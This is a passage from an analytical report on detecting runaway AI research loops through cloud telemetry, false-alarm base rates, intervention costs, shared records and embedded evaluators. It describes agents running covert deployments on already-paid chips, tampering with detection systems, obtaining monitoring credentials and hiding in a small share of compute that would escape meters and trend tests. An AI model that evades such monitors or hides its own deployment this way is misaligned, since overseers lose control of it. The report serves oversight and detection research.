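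A rise in computing's share of a company's spending is also ambiguous. It could mean that agents are replacing staff, chips have become more expensive, or the company is training a larger model. A cloud host sees only its own part of the company's computing bill and none of the payroll. Epoch AI tried to break down three AI companies' spending using published and leaked accounts, but could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

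The other measures have no real counterpart in telemetry. They include how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes or shapes major decisions, how many faults reviewers find in AI-written work, how often AI systems try to sabotage research, and what agents are allowed to do without approval. These measures bear most directly on whether people are still directing the research.

An outside group trying to detect acceleration may do better with benchmark scores than with spending data. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two to three months, somewhat sooner than the 17 weeks in the trend test. Benchmarks measure what models can do, so this method would catch progress from better ideas. But it requires access to the models, and a company could run a loop for months before letting outsiders test the results. The AI systems in a runaway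 loop would have even less reason to submit their models for testing.

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures lag behind events. They also describe a case that most trend-based tests would miss. Suppose AI does nearly all of a company's research, but people still choose the overall direction, which holds up progress. The measures would already show high automation without much acceleration. If AI then took over that last task, progress might speed up dramatically while the measures barely changed.

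A company might also understate its automation to avoid regulation, and an outsider's crude figures would be useful for checking its claims. If a developer reported that agents did little of its research, but its cloud host found that it had begun using more compute for inference than for training despite having few customers, the report would be hard to reconcile with the host's data.

### A deployment on computing that is already paid for

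Everything so far assumes that the loop has its own bill or job log. In a more troubling scenario, agents inside an AI company set up a covert deployment, a group of copies that keeps running without permission on chips the company has already bought or rented. The agents interfere with the systems that might find them. The company keeps adding chips and building better models for its own reasons, and the deployment uses both. As staff hand more of the research to AI, some of it goes to the deployment.

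Nobody has reported an accelerating research loop, but a cloud host would have almost nothing to detect if one occurred. If the company paid for a fixed number of chips, its bill would not change.

A small share of a large company's computing could also support a great deal of research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. One per cent of that is $500 million, about as much as Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on all the final training runs for its released models in 2024. A deployment that kept a constant 1% share of the computing would triple along with the budget.

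In the trend test, an extra 1% of launches would amount to a twentieth of the ordinary weekly noise. A developer whose research cluster already wastes much of its computing would also have trouble noticing a little more that produced no results. At Acme, jobs that ran to completion used only 20% to 30% of the chip resources, and the rest went to jobs that failed or were stopped.

The developer's best chance of recognising an accelerating loop would be to match every chip-hour to a person who requested the job and can explain its purpose. A cloud host can't do this because it doesn't know who works for the tenant or what they requested, and some developers have no outside host. The developer's accounting would also depend on records that the agents could not alter, and OpenAI's agents had already obtained credentials for one monitoring tool in July.

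## How many false alarms would there be, and what would they cost?

An operator that can't match chip-hours to people has to rely on alarms, and most of its alarms could be false even if its detector rarely makes a mistake. Bayes' rule gives the precision from the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* × *d* is the share of tenants who are true cases and raise an alarm, and (1 − *b*) × *f* is the share who are innocent and raise one. If true cases are very rare, even a small *f* can make the second share much larger than the first.

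In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the rule to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The example is a small office whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day, of which 20 are signs of an attack (two intrusions, ten records each). If the software catches all 20, about two-thirds of its alarms are true at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are true at 1 in 1,000. The detection rate matters much less. If it falls from 100% to 70% while the false-positive rate stays at 1 in 100,000, the share of true alarms falls only from 66% to 58%.

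Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Research on power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators lose all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

### Ten true cases among 100,000 tenants

Rahman and Tajdari's chip classifier had a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Suppose a cloud host with 100,000 tenants checks each of them once with a detector that has the same rates for runaways, and that ten tenants are true cases:

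| | Tenants | Share that raise an alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10 | 98.9% | 9.9 |
| Innocent tenants | 99,990 | 3.06% | 3,060 |

Precision is 0.32%, which means about one alarm in 310 is true. The same error rates gave a precision of 97.4% in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, where true cases were far more common.

A perfect detection rate would raise precision only to 0.33%. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, roughly 300 times lower than in the experiment. The classifier outputs a probability that a chip is training, so the host could reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold. Rahman and Tajdari expect a cloud company to do this to avoid flagging legitimate customers. A higher threshold would also miss more true cases.

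The host would also have trouble confirming that it had reached a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent innocent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. The experiment included 537 runs that were not training, so even if none of them raised a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 0.56%. The host would need about 30,000 innocent cases that resemble its real customers.

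Detecting runaways is harder still, because the classifier detects training, which is legal and common. If 30% of the innocent tenants train models, the classifier will correctly flag nearly all of them as training, but none of those alarms will point to a runaway. The host then gets about 31,800 false alarms alongside the 9.9 true ones, and precision falls to 0.03%, or about one true alarm in 3,200.

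### Checking again

One obvious remedy is to check each tenant several times and act only if every check raises an alarm. (Acting on *any* alarm would do the opposite. At a 3.06% false-positive rate, 24 independent hourly checks would flag 53% of innocent tenants within a day.)

Repetition works extremely well if the errors are independent. Two checks would both flag an innocent tenant 0.0306² = 0.094% of the time, and three checks 0.003% of the time. But suppose that 1% of innocent tenants do work that always looks suspicious to the detector, and that only the remaining errors are random:

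| Checks that must all raise an alarm | True alarms | False alarms if errors are independent | Precision | False alarms if 1% of tenants always look suspicious | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 3,060 | 0.32% | 3,060 | 0.32% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 94 | 9.5% | 1,043 | 0.93% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 3 | 77% | 1,001 | 0.96% |

In the second case, precision stays below 1% no matter how many checks the host makes. It would be slightly lower after ten checks than after three, because the host would have lost about one more true case.

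Persistent errors are likely in practice. A tenant's service that reads long documents today will probably do so tomorrow, and one of the classifiers that Kimpson tested flagged all ordinary prompt reading as training. Repeated checks work better against brief disturbances, such as a chip loading a model when the detector takes a measurement.

### Adding a different signal

A second kind of record might clear the tenants that the first one keeps flagging. Suppose a network detector catches 90% of true cases and flags 5% of innocent tenants, and the host acts only when both detectors raise an alarm. It would catch 0.989 × 0.9 = 89% of true cases. The number of false alarms depends on how often the network detector flags the 3,060 tenants that the chip detector has already flagged by mistake:

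- If it flags 5% of them, as it does other innocent tenants, 153 false alarms remain and precision is 5.5%.
- If it flags half of them, 1,530 remain and precision is 0.58%.

The second outcome is plausible when one innocent event affects both records, as when a tenant gives its staff coding agents.

The host should therefore choose signals that give false alarms for different reasons. A chip classifier may misclassify prompt reading as training, while an alarm for stolen passwords may go off when someone logs in on a business trip. Few innocent tenants would set off both at once. But requiring two alarms helps only if runaways usually trigger both. An agent using its owner's normal credentials would never set off the login alarm, so this pair would be poor at finding runaways.

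### Rules written for attackers

Security software already mistakes ordinary agents for intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined alerts from the company's security software on customers' Windows computers. Over seven days in June 2026, coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex triggered many of the rules that look for behaviour typical of intruders.

Among the rules that block an action, 56.2% of hits concerned access to stored passwords and similar secrets, and 28.8% concerned the way agents ran programs. Sophos counted affected machines, so one busy agent could not dominate the figures. In one case, an agent decrypted a web browser's saved data while using a popular add-on to control the browser. Password thieves also decrypt this data, but Sophos judged this case almost certainly harmless.

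In another case, Codex tried to install Python from its official website. The security software blocked its first method as typical of attackers. The agent tried several variations, then switched to another method that attackers also use, and the software blocked that too. Security analysts used to treat such persistence as a sign of a human intruder, because a simple script would have stopped. Sophos now considers it routine for harmless agents.

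A detector's false-positive rate can therefore rise even if the detector stays the same. One of Sophos's rules, more than five years old, looked for mildly disguised commands. Agents wrote ordinary commands in a similar style, so Sophos had to adjust the rule. Any false-positive rate an operator measured before its tenants adopted agents is probably out of date.

The percentages show what share of the hits came from each type of behaviour, not how often an agent raises an alarm. Sophos calls the analysis a first look at a short period and says the shift is not large yet. It also argues that some of these rules should keep blocking, because a program that dumps stored passwords is risky whoever started it. A false alarm about an attacker can therefore still alert the owner to something they would want to stop.

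Authorised agents are a bigger problem for an operator looking for runaways than for one looking for human intruders. If 90% of runaway agents and 60% of authorised ones keep trying new methods after being blocked, seeing this behaviour multiplies the odds that an agent is a runaway by only 1.5.

### What false alarms cost elsewhere

Payment companies have an easier detection problem. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, a survey of 1,278 people who manage online payments and fraud for merchants, the average fraud rate was 3.5% of orders, 350 times the base rate in the cloud example. If a detector with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates screened these orders, about 54% of the orders it flagged would be fraudulent.

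Even so, refusing genuine payments is expensive. *The Smart Approval Advantage* (van Wezel and Shipper, 2026) estimates that it cost the card industry $213 billion worldwide in 2025 and expects the figure to reach $297 billion by 2029. A third of the financial institutions studied had lost 2% to 5% of their customers. After a refused payment, many cardholders use another card without complaining, and they may keep using it.

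Finextra's *Are false declines costing you more than actual fraud?* cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that false declines make up 19% of the total cost of fraud, while fraud losses make up 7%. It also cites the payment company Worldpay's figure that 11% of online transactions in the United States are false declines. If that is right, and the 3.5% fraud rate applies to those transactions too, sellers and banks refuse about three genuine orders for every fraudulent one attempted. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* estimated that false declines affected about one consumer in 15 in 2017.

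When a website wrongly limits one address, it can affect many people, because internet providers that are short of addresses often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed) found that websites using Cloudflare limited requests from these shared addresses three times as often as from other addresses. The sites were probably reacting to the number of requests, which is higher when many people share an address. Bots don't explain the difference, because the median share of bot requests was almost the same (4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for the rest) and the average was lower for shared addresses. This mostly affects users in developing regions, especially Africa and parts of Asia, where providers have fewer addresses per customer.

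A single cloud tenant can also serve many people. Railway, a company that hosts other people's software, has more than three million users and runs part of its service on Google Cloud. Google Cloud suspended Railway's account on 19 May 2026. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes the suspension as an incorrect automated action that also affected many other Google customers.

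Google restored access to the account within about ten minutes, but the outage lasted around eight hours because storage, machines and networking had to recover separately. Railway also ran workloads on its own hardware and at Amazon, and those kept working at first. They became unreachable when the saved routing information for them expired, because the system that renewed it was at Google. Railway accepted responsibility for that dependency.

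According to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026), Google had seen a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users, but Khanduri and De Arkland say nobody contacted individual customers beforehand. While looking for one of the better-understood forms of cloud abuse, Google shut down a customer that reportedly spends at least $10 million a year with it. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Railway customer who had to make an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud, and reports that Google gave no public explanation.

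Nobody publishes the share of cloud suspensions that are mistakes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts from its AI service in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans. At least 0.37% of the bans were wrong by Anthropic's own judgement. The true share is probably higher, because some wrongly banned users won't have appealed. It is probably lower than the 10.6% of appeals that succeeded, because wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal than others. These figures are only a rough guide to cloud suspensions, partly because Anthropic can read prompts and a cloud host can't.

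### Alerts that nobody reads

An operator could investigate every alarm before acting if it had enough staff. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) reports a mid-2025 survey of 300 security professionals, who estimated that 46% of alerts were false and that their teams never investigated 42% of alerts. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes a later survey of 250 professionals, who estimated that 28% of alerts were not investigated. Companies that sell security software commissioned both surveys and had an interest in finding that teams were overworked.

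In the second survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later turned out to be a serious incident. Two in five had switched off a detection rule, or considered it, because they couldn't keep up with its alerts. This is close to what Axelsson predicted in 2000. Investigating an alert doesn't guarantee the right response either. OpenAI's staff investigated the June port sweep and let the run continue.

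The average investigation took 75 minutes. At that pace, the 3,070 alarms in the cloud example would take about 3,800 hours to investigate, or roughly two years' work for one person. A host would need about two dozen staff to check its tenants monthly, or 480 to check them daily. At $100 an hour, each round of checks would cost about $384,000, or $39,000 for every true case among the alarms. That is cheap if the investigations reach the right answer, but an analyst at a cloud host would often have to wait for the tenant to explain what it was doing.

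### When is it worth acting?

Precision alone doesn't determine whether to act on an alarm, because the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged tenant is a true case, *C* the cost of intervening against an innocent tenant, and *L* the loss from leaving a true case alone:

| | Tenant is innocent | Tenant is a true case |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | *C* | 0 |
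| Do nothing | 0 | *L* |

The average cost of intervening is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the average cost of doing nothing is *p* × *L*. Intervening is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Low precision alone doesn't make the method useless. If a wrongful suspension costs $1 million and a missed runaway costs $1 billion, suspending flagged tenants is worthwhile when the alarm's precision is above 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. A precision of 0.32% is above that threshold. Suspending all 3,070 flagged tenants would cost the innocent ones $3.06 billion and prevent $9.9 billion in losses.

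However, the alarm fails the test if lawful training is included, because precision is then 0.03% and the host would impose $32 billion in costs to prevent the same $9.9 billion in losses. The rule also assumes that intervening always works. If the alarm usually comes after the agents have copied themselves elsewhere, and suspension prevents only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to about 1% and even the alarm with 0.32% precision fails.

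The figure for *C* is only an average. For a small tenant running overnight experiments, a few lost hours might cost a few hundred dollars. For Railway, $1 million would be about 33 cents per user for an eight-hour outage, which seems low.

### How large is the loss?

*L* is much more uncertain than *C*. The agents found in 2026 stole credentials, overloaded a service and filled websites with messages, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion per case. Most of the concern is about rare cases that could be much worse, so the average damage depends on how rare they are.

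Suppose most runaways do $1 million of damage but a few do $100 billion. If one in 100 does $100 billion, the average loss is about $1 billion and the threshold for suspension is 0.1%. If one in 10,000 does, the average is about $11 million and the threshold is 8.3%. An alarm with a 0.32% chance of being real justifies suspension in the first case but falls far short of the threshold in the second. Nobody has data that could distinguish the two cases.

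Someone who thinks a runaway could permanently take control away from people might put *L* higher still. Once *L* exceeds about $10 billion, the threshold falls below 0.01%, the base rate in the example, so under the rule the host should suspend all 100,000 tenants without using a detector. But *C* would not stay at $1 million per tenant if the host did that. When one company is shut down, its customers can often work around it, but shutting down an entire cloud would stop hospitals, banks and the services to which those customers might otherwise have moved. A very large *L* can justify acting on weak evidence, but the host then has to count the cost of all its interventions together.

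### Who pays for a mistake?

The rule minimises total cost, but the host making the decision pays only part of it. If the host wrongly suspended a tenant, it might lose $200,000 in fees and compensation, while the tenant and its users bore the rest. If agents escaped from one of its tenants, the host might lose $1 million in reputation and legal costs, while the public bore nearly all of the $1 billion. The host's own threshold would be 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 17%, compared with 0.1% for everyone together. The host would therefore ignore many alarms worth acting on, particularly if the tenant was an AI developer that provided much of its revenue.

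The same host could be too slow to act against suspected runaways but too quick to suspend tenants suspected of cryptocurrency mining. If it misses a miner, it often has to absorb or refund the bill for the stolen computing, while much of the harm from a wrongful suspension falls on the tenant's customers.

A rule requiring hosts to pay for wrongful suspensions would protect tenants, but it would further raise hosts' threshold for suspending them. Hosts would have reason to lower that threshold only if they also bore more of the loss from failing to stop a real runaway, or if someone else compensated tenants for honest mistakes.

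### Asking, slowing and suspending

Suspension is not the only response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes a detector useless, and proposes policies based on how long to wait before responding. A cloud host could also begin with something milder. The table uses invented costs and effects for three responses, and shows how likely a true case must be before each becomes the best choice:

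| Response | Cost to an innocent tenant | Share of the loss it prevents | Minimum probability if *L* is $1 billion | Minimum probability if *L* is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the tenant | $1,000 | 10% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Slow its work | $50,000 | 50% | 0.012% | 0.12% |
| Suspend it | $1 million | 90% | 0.24% | 2.3% |

Each threshold comes from applying the rule to the extra cost and benefit of that step. Suspending a tenant instead of slowing it costs an innocent tenant another $950,000 and prevents another 40% of the loss. If *L* is $1 billion, the threshold is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 400), in millions of dollars, or 0.24%.

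An alarm with a precision of 0.32% would justify suspension if *L* is $1 billion, but only slowing if it is $100 million. At a precision of 0.03%, the best responses would be slowing and querying. Even a weak alarm can be useful because the operator has options between an expensive response and none.

A query also produces new evidence. Suppose 95% of innocent tenants can give an explanation that the host can check, but only 20% of true cases can. Of the 3,070 flagged tenants, about 161 would remain under suspicion, including eight true cases. Precision would rise from 0.32% to 4.9%, enough to justify suspension even if *L* is only $100 million. The host would miss two true cases whose tenants gave convincing answers, perhaps because their staff believed that the agents were doing authorised work.

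Payment companies already use a middle step of this kind. Merchants in Visa's survey had people review 21% of their orders, down from 25% in 2024. A person can review an order in a few minutes, but a tenant might take days to explain thousands of jobs, and the agents might use that time to finish what they were doing. If the agents can read the tenant's email, they might see the query first or answer it themselves. The host would need to contact a known person another way, such as by calling a telephone number the tenant registered when opening the account.

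When a model could be copied out of the data center within minutes, the host may do better to limit the tenant's outbound traffic before investigating. Most of an innocent tenant's machines would keep running, and the host could lift the limit as soon as the tenant explained the activity. A suspension is harder to undo, as Railway's eight-hour recovery showed. But even a traffic limit could cut off customers if the tenant was serving many of them at the time, so the host would do best to limit only traffic to new destinations.

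## Who could combine the signals, and what more would they need to see?

An operator with a weak alarm can question its tenant, or it can ask the other companies whose machines the agents are using. Suppose the tenant with 200 accelerators has agents that call a model in one cloud, run their code in a second and save their results in a third:

| Company | What its records show | Likely interpretation |
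|---|---|---|
| Host of the AI model | More inference for one of thousands of customers | A good customer |
| Host of the accelerators | Short jobs at all hours, with small requests to an AI service | A busy research team |
| Storage company | A steadily growing collection of small files | Logs or backups |

The company hosting the accelerators is best placed to combine the signals, because its flow records include connections to the other two companies. But it can't tell which account the agents use at the AI service, or whether agents elsewhere use the same account. The AI service and the storage company may never exchange any traffic, so neither has a reason to contact the other.

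Two companies can easily match their records of a connection because both logs contain the same addresses and ports at nearly the same time. Matching is harder when many customers share an address or when the connection passes through a content delivery network. Rare details then work better, such as the credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face had both found in July.

Companies could look for such matches without exchanging customer lists. Each could run its identifiers, such as payment cards and outside accounts, through the same hash function, which turns them into codes that are hard to reverse, and the companies could then compare the codes. Hashing alone wouldn't protect short identifiers. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, for example, and a computer can quickly hash them all to find which one produced a given code. A neutral body would probably have to hold a secret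 key that goes into every hash.

### Training runs split between providers

The most detailed proposal for combining records concerns large training runs. A law that applies above a certain amount of computing gives developers a reason to divide a run among several accounts or companies, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that hosts could catch this in two steps:

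1. Each host compares a job's total operations, operations per second and traffic between machines with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training.
2. Someone adds up each customer's suspected training jobs across all hosts, including jobs that run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, an inspector looks more closely.

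Suppose the legal threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the figure in a US order that is no longer in force. Forty jobs of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would each be 97% below the threshold, but together they would exceed it, at 1.2 × 10²⁶. Seferis and Fist suggest counting jobs of about 10²⁴ operations or more, which would include all forty.

Seferis and Fist didn't test the method on real or simulated records. Their case assumes that fewer than ten companies can host such runs, that these hosts record the necessary measurements, know who their customers are, and report large jobs to one another or to a central body, and that developers want to finish a model within about 18 months. They acknowledge that the reporting is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate. The assumption that hosts know their customers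 is also doubtful. Anthropic's report of 24,000 fraudulent accounts shows how many false customers one operation can create, although renting thousands of chips under a false name is presumably harder than opening a chatbot account.

The method would fail if the parts of a divided run hardly needed to communicate. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that reduced communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers, and they doubt that this would work at the largest scale. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Seferis and Fist also treat a training job as suspicious if it exchanges data with the outside world, but reinforcement learning with web-browsing agents would do this routinely.

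For runaway research, the bigger problem is again scale. If each of the tenant's 200 accelerators performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would take about 40 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The small models that a research loop trains may also never become part of anything larger.

Focusing on the largest runs makes false alarms manageable. A host might have only a few dozen customers who could pay for such a run, so it could investigate every alarm they triggered.

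### Four roles for a cloud company

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud companies in 2024. Each exists to some extent in late 2026:

| Role | What it involves | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protecting models, data and machines from theft and attack | Routine |
| Record keeper | Keeping selected records of who used how much computing | Routine for billing and fraud detection |
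| Verifier | Checking who customers are and what they run | Some identity and payment checks; checks on AI work are largely experimental |
| Enforcer | Restricting or ending a customer's access | Routine for fraud and abuse |

Verification is the weak point. A host can cut off a large customer within minutes, as Google did when it mistakenly suspended Railway, but it has no comparably reliable way to find out what the customer's machines were doing.

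Heim and colleagues point out that governments already use private companies this way. Banks must keep records, verify identities and act against illicit payments, and some laws require cloud companies to report images of child sexual abuse. Those laws specify what the company is looking for, but nobody has written a comparable definition of a runaway that a host could apply to a job log.

Enforcement also has limited reach. Ansari notes that a customer cut off by one host can move to another, perhaps in a country with looser rules, and that a host has no power over machines it doesn't own. Agents that had copied themselves to three clouds would survive a suspension by one provider, so hosts would have to coordinate their response as well as their detection.

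Some researchers have proposed chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. In one version Ansari describes, a chip whose licence expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. This would work on any machine containing such chips, whoever owned it. But the technology still needs research, and many governments would object to a foreign power controlling the licences.

### What each further kind of access would settle

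An operator could learn more than telemetry shows if its customers agreed, or if a law required them to. The table starts with the least intrusive information:

| Added information | Which of the five claims it helps to settle | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | None directly, but it suggests whether AI research is likely | Anonymity |
| Declared purpose | That agents are at work, and that they are doing AI research, if the declaration is true | Business plans |
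| Signed chip records | That AI is running | The amount of computing, and possibly details of the software |
| Agents' logs | That agents are at work, what research they are doing and often whether a person is steering | Prompts, answers and any personal data in them |
| Written reasoning | Whether a person is steering, and what the agent is trying to do | Unfinished ideas and trade secrets |

Knowing which tenants are AI developers would help the host because it could search a group with a higher base rate. In the earlier example, ten true cases among 100,000 tenants gave a precision of 0.32%. If eight of the ten were among 100 AI developers and the host checked only those developers, it would miss the other two cases, but precision would rise to about 74% at the same error rates. The false-positive rate would probably be much higher for AI developers, because their ordinary work looks more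 like a runaway. But even if the detector flagged half of the innocent developers, precision would be about 15%, roughly 46 times the original figure.

A declared purpose gives the host something to check telemetry against, and it can also include the name of a person who is supposed to be in charge. The other kinds of record in the table don't necessarily include one.

Signed chip records would address the problem of forged counters. According to Ansari, the manufacturer builds secret keys into each Nvidia H100 chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is genuine. It can then produce a signed report of its state, and an inspector can check the signature. In principle, such a report could give strong evidence of a single fact, such as that a run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model or the data.

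When Ansari wrote in April 2026, the H100's version did not yet cover work spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested adding this to its next generation. Ansari also cites an estimate that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Some hosts already have access to logs of what agents do. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Agent Anomaly Detection, a service that was in private preview in September. A simple statistical check scans all of an agent's traffic for unusual sessions, and a language model then examines those sessions. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* lists the behaviours the service looks for, including agents abandoning their assigned role and "runaway over-consumption" of computing. These behaviours are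 close to those of self-directed agents, but the documentation gives no detection rate or false-positive rate.

In one of Pogorelec's examples, an agent retrieves a company's whole catalogue by asking for 100 items at a time. It causes no errors and breaks no explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. The logs contain the user's request, so an analyst could check whether the user wanted the whole catalogue. Flow records would show only a series of similar downloads.

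The service covers only agents that run on Google's own platform and use its development kit. The customer must also switch it on and allow it to record prompts and responses. Google Cloud states that the service can't discover agents that don't meet these criteria. It would therefore be better at detecting misbehavior by a registered agent than at finding a copy that the agent had started elsewhere. The host would have to rely on telemetry for agents outside the service. Google already sells a separate tool that looks for connections to known malicious addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

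The agents' written reasoning is the most revealing of these records and, according to OpenAI, would have given early warning of the breach of Hugging Face. It is also the hardest to justify collecting from every customer, because it may include confidential plans and any personal data the agent was reading. A host could intrude less by collecting only telemetry from most customers and asking for logs after an alarm, but this would work only if the customer had kept the logs where the agents couldn't change them.

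None of this directly establishes that research is speeding up. For that, an investigator would also need to see the research results and have a way to judge them.

### When the laboratory owns its data centres

A laboratory that runs its own data centres has no outside host to keep records or ask questions. Heim and colleagues argue that a company supplying its own computing should have the same duties as an outside host, so that it can't avoid them by calling the use internal. Under that rule, however, the company would be reporting on its own activity.

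Outsiders could still measure power and network traffic at the site's boundary. Nobody doubts that a known AI laboratory is running AI, so these measurements would be more useful for checking a promise to stop. If a laboratory agreed to pause its largest training runs for two months, a meter might well show that it had started one, but not whether people or agents were directing the experiments that continued.

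Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a harder version of this problem, in which governments check whether a rival state is hiding the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They describe six layers of verification:

| Layer | What it would provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Trustworthy traces of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
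| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | A check that the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | A check that the declared work adds up to the total | Inspectors probably need their own trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
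| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the laboratory's help | Other countries can't easily verify it |

Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around the first three layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but they are better at detecting a human conspiracy than a runaway. Whistleblowing works when someone knows a secret, but staff may not know that agents have escaped their supervision. Sometimes they do, as when one team at OpenAI saw an agent using the unauthorised message board about six weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. An outside body that received reports from staff might have taken it more seriously.

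A third possibility is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies give these evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, which had helped to investigate OpenAI's agents, had begun to receive such access. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Another of the five is a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

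By then METR had almost finished an 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined internal test results for released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing data, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The pace estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falling to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

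This is the closest anyone has come to measuring an accelerating research loop from outside the company running it, although the loop, if it is one, is authorised. Training computation is the only item on METR's list that a cloud host or a power meter could have helped to measure, and METR was confident that faster growth in it did not explain the acceleration. An operator relying on training computation would therefore probably have missed the change.

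Even METR had trouble interpreting what it saw, because much of the evidence had several plausible explanations. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too closely tied to the company to provide a real check, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

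Later events support only part of this criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR was evidently willing to question Anthropic's judgement in public. The objection about authority still stands, because the arrangement is voluntary. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed in September, is also voluntary.

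Evaluators could use readings from a power meter that the company doesn't control to roughly estimate the site's total computing, then check whether jobs with a named, responsible person add up to that total. This might expose a large unauthorised deployment, but not one using 1% of the chips, because even the tightest power-based estimate in the experiments left about 6% of a machine's capacity unexplained. Evaluators would have to find a deployment that small in the logs, and they would probably need AI to help read them.

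### What the law requires and permits

Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, called for US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to domestic customers. The Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Ansari considers the order useful evidence that such reporting is feasible, but notes that nobody tested its accuracy when customers try to evade it.

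A narrower US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To comply, an operator has to know who its large customers are, which would also help it respond to an alarm. But the rule applies based on who uses the chips, so it would not cover an American company's runaway agents.

Other laws place duties on AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, including incident reporting, on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures for training computation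 and have no independent way to check them. Developers can also report only the incidents they notice and recognise. A cloud host that noticed first could warn the developer, but the state laws don't require the host to report.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally prevents a cloud company from giving customer records to the government without legal process or the customer's consent. The act is less strict about giving other companies records that don't include the content of communications, so a host might find it easier to send a suspicious job log to a competitor than to a government agency, though contracts and other laws may still forbid this. The act makes an exception when the host believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury, but a doubled bill and a night of short jobs are unlikely to qualify.

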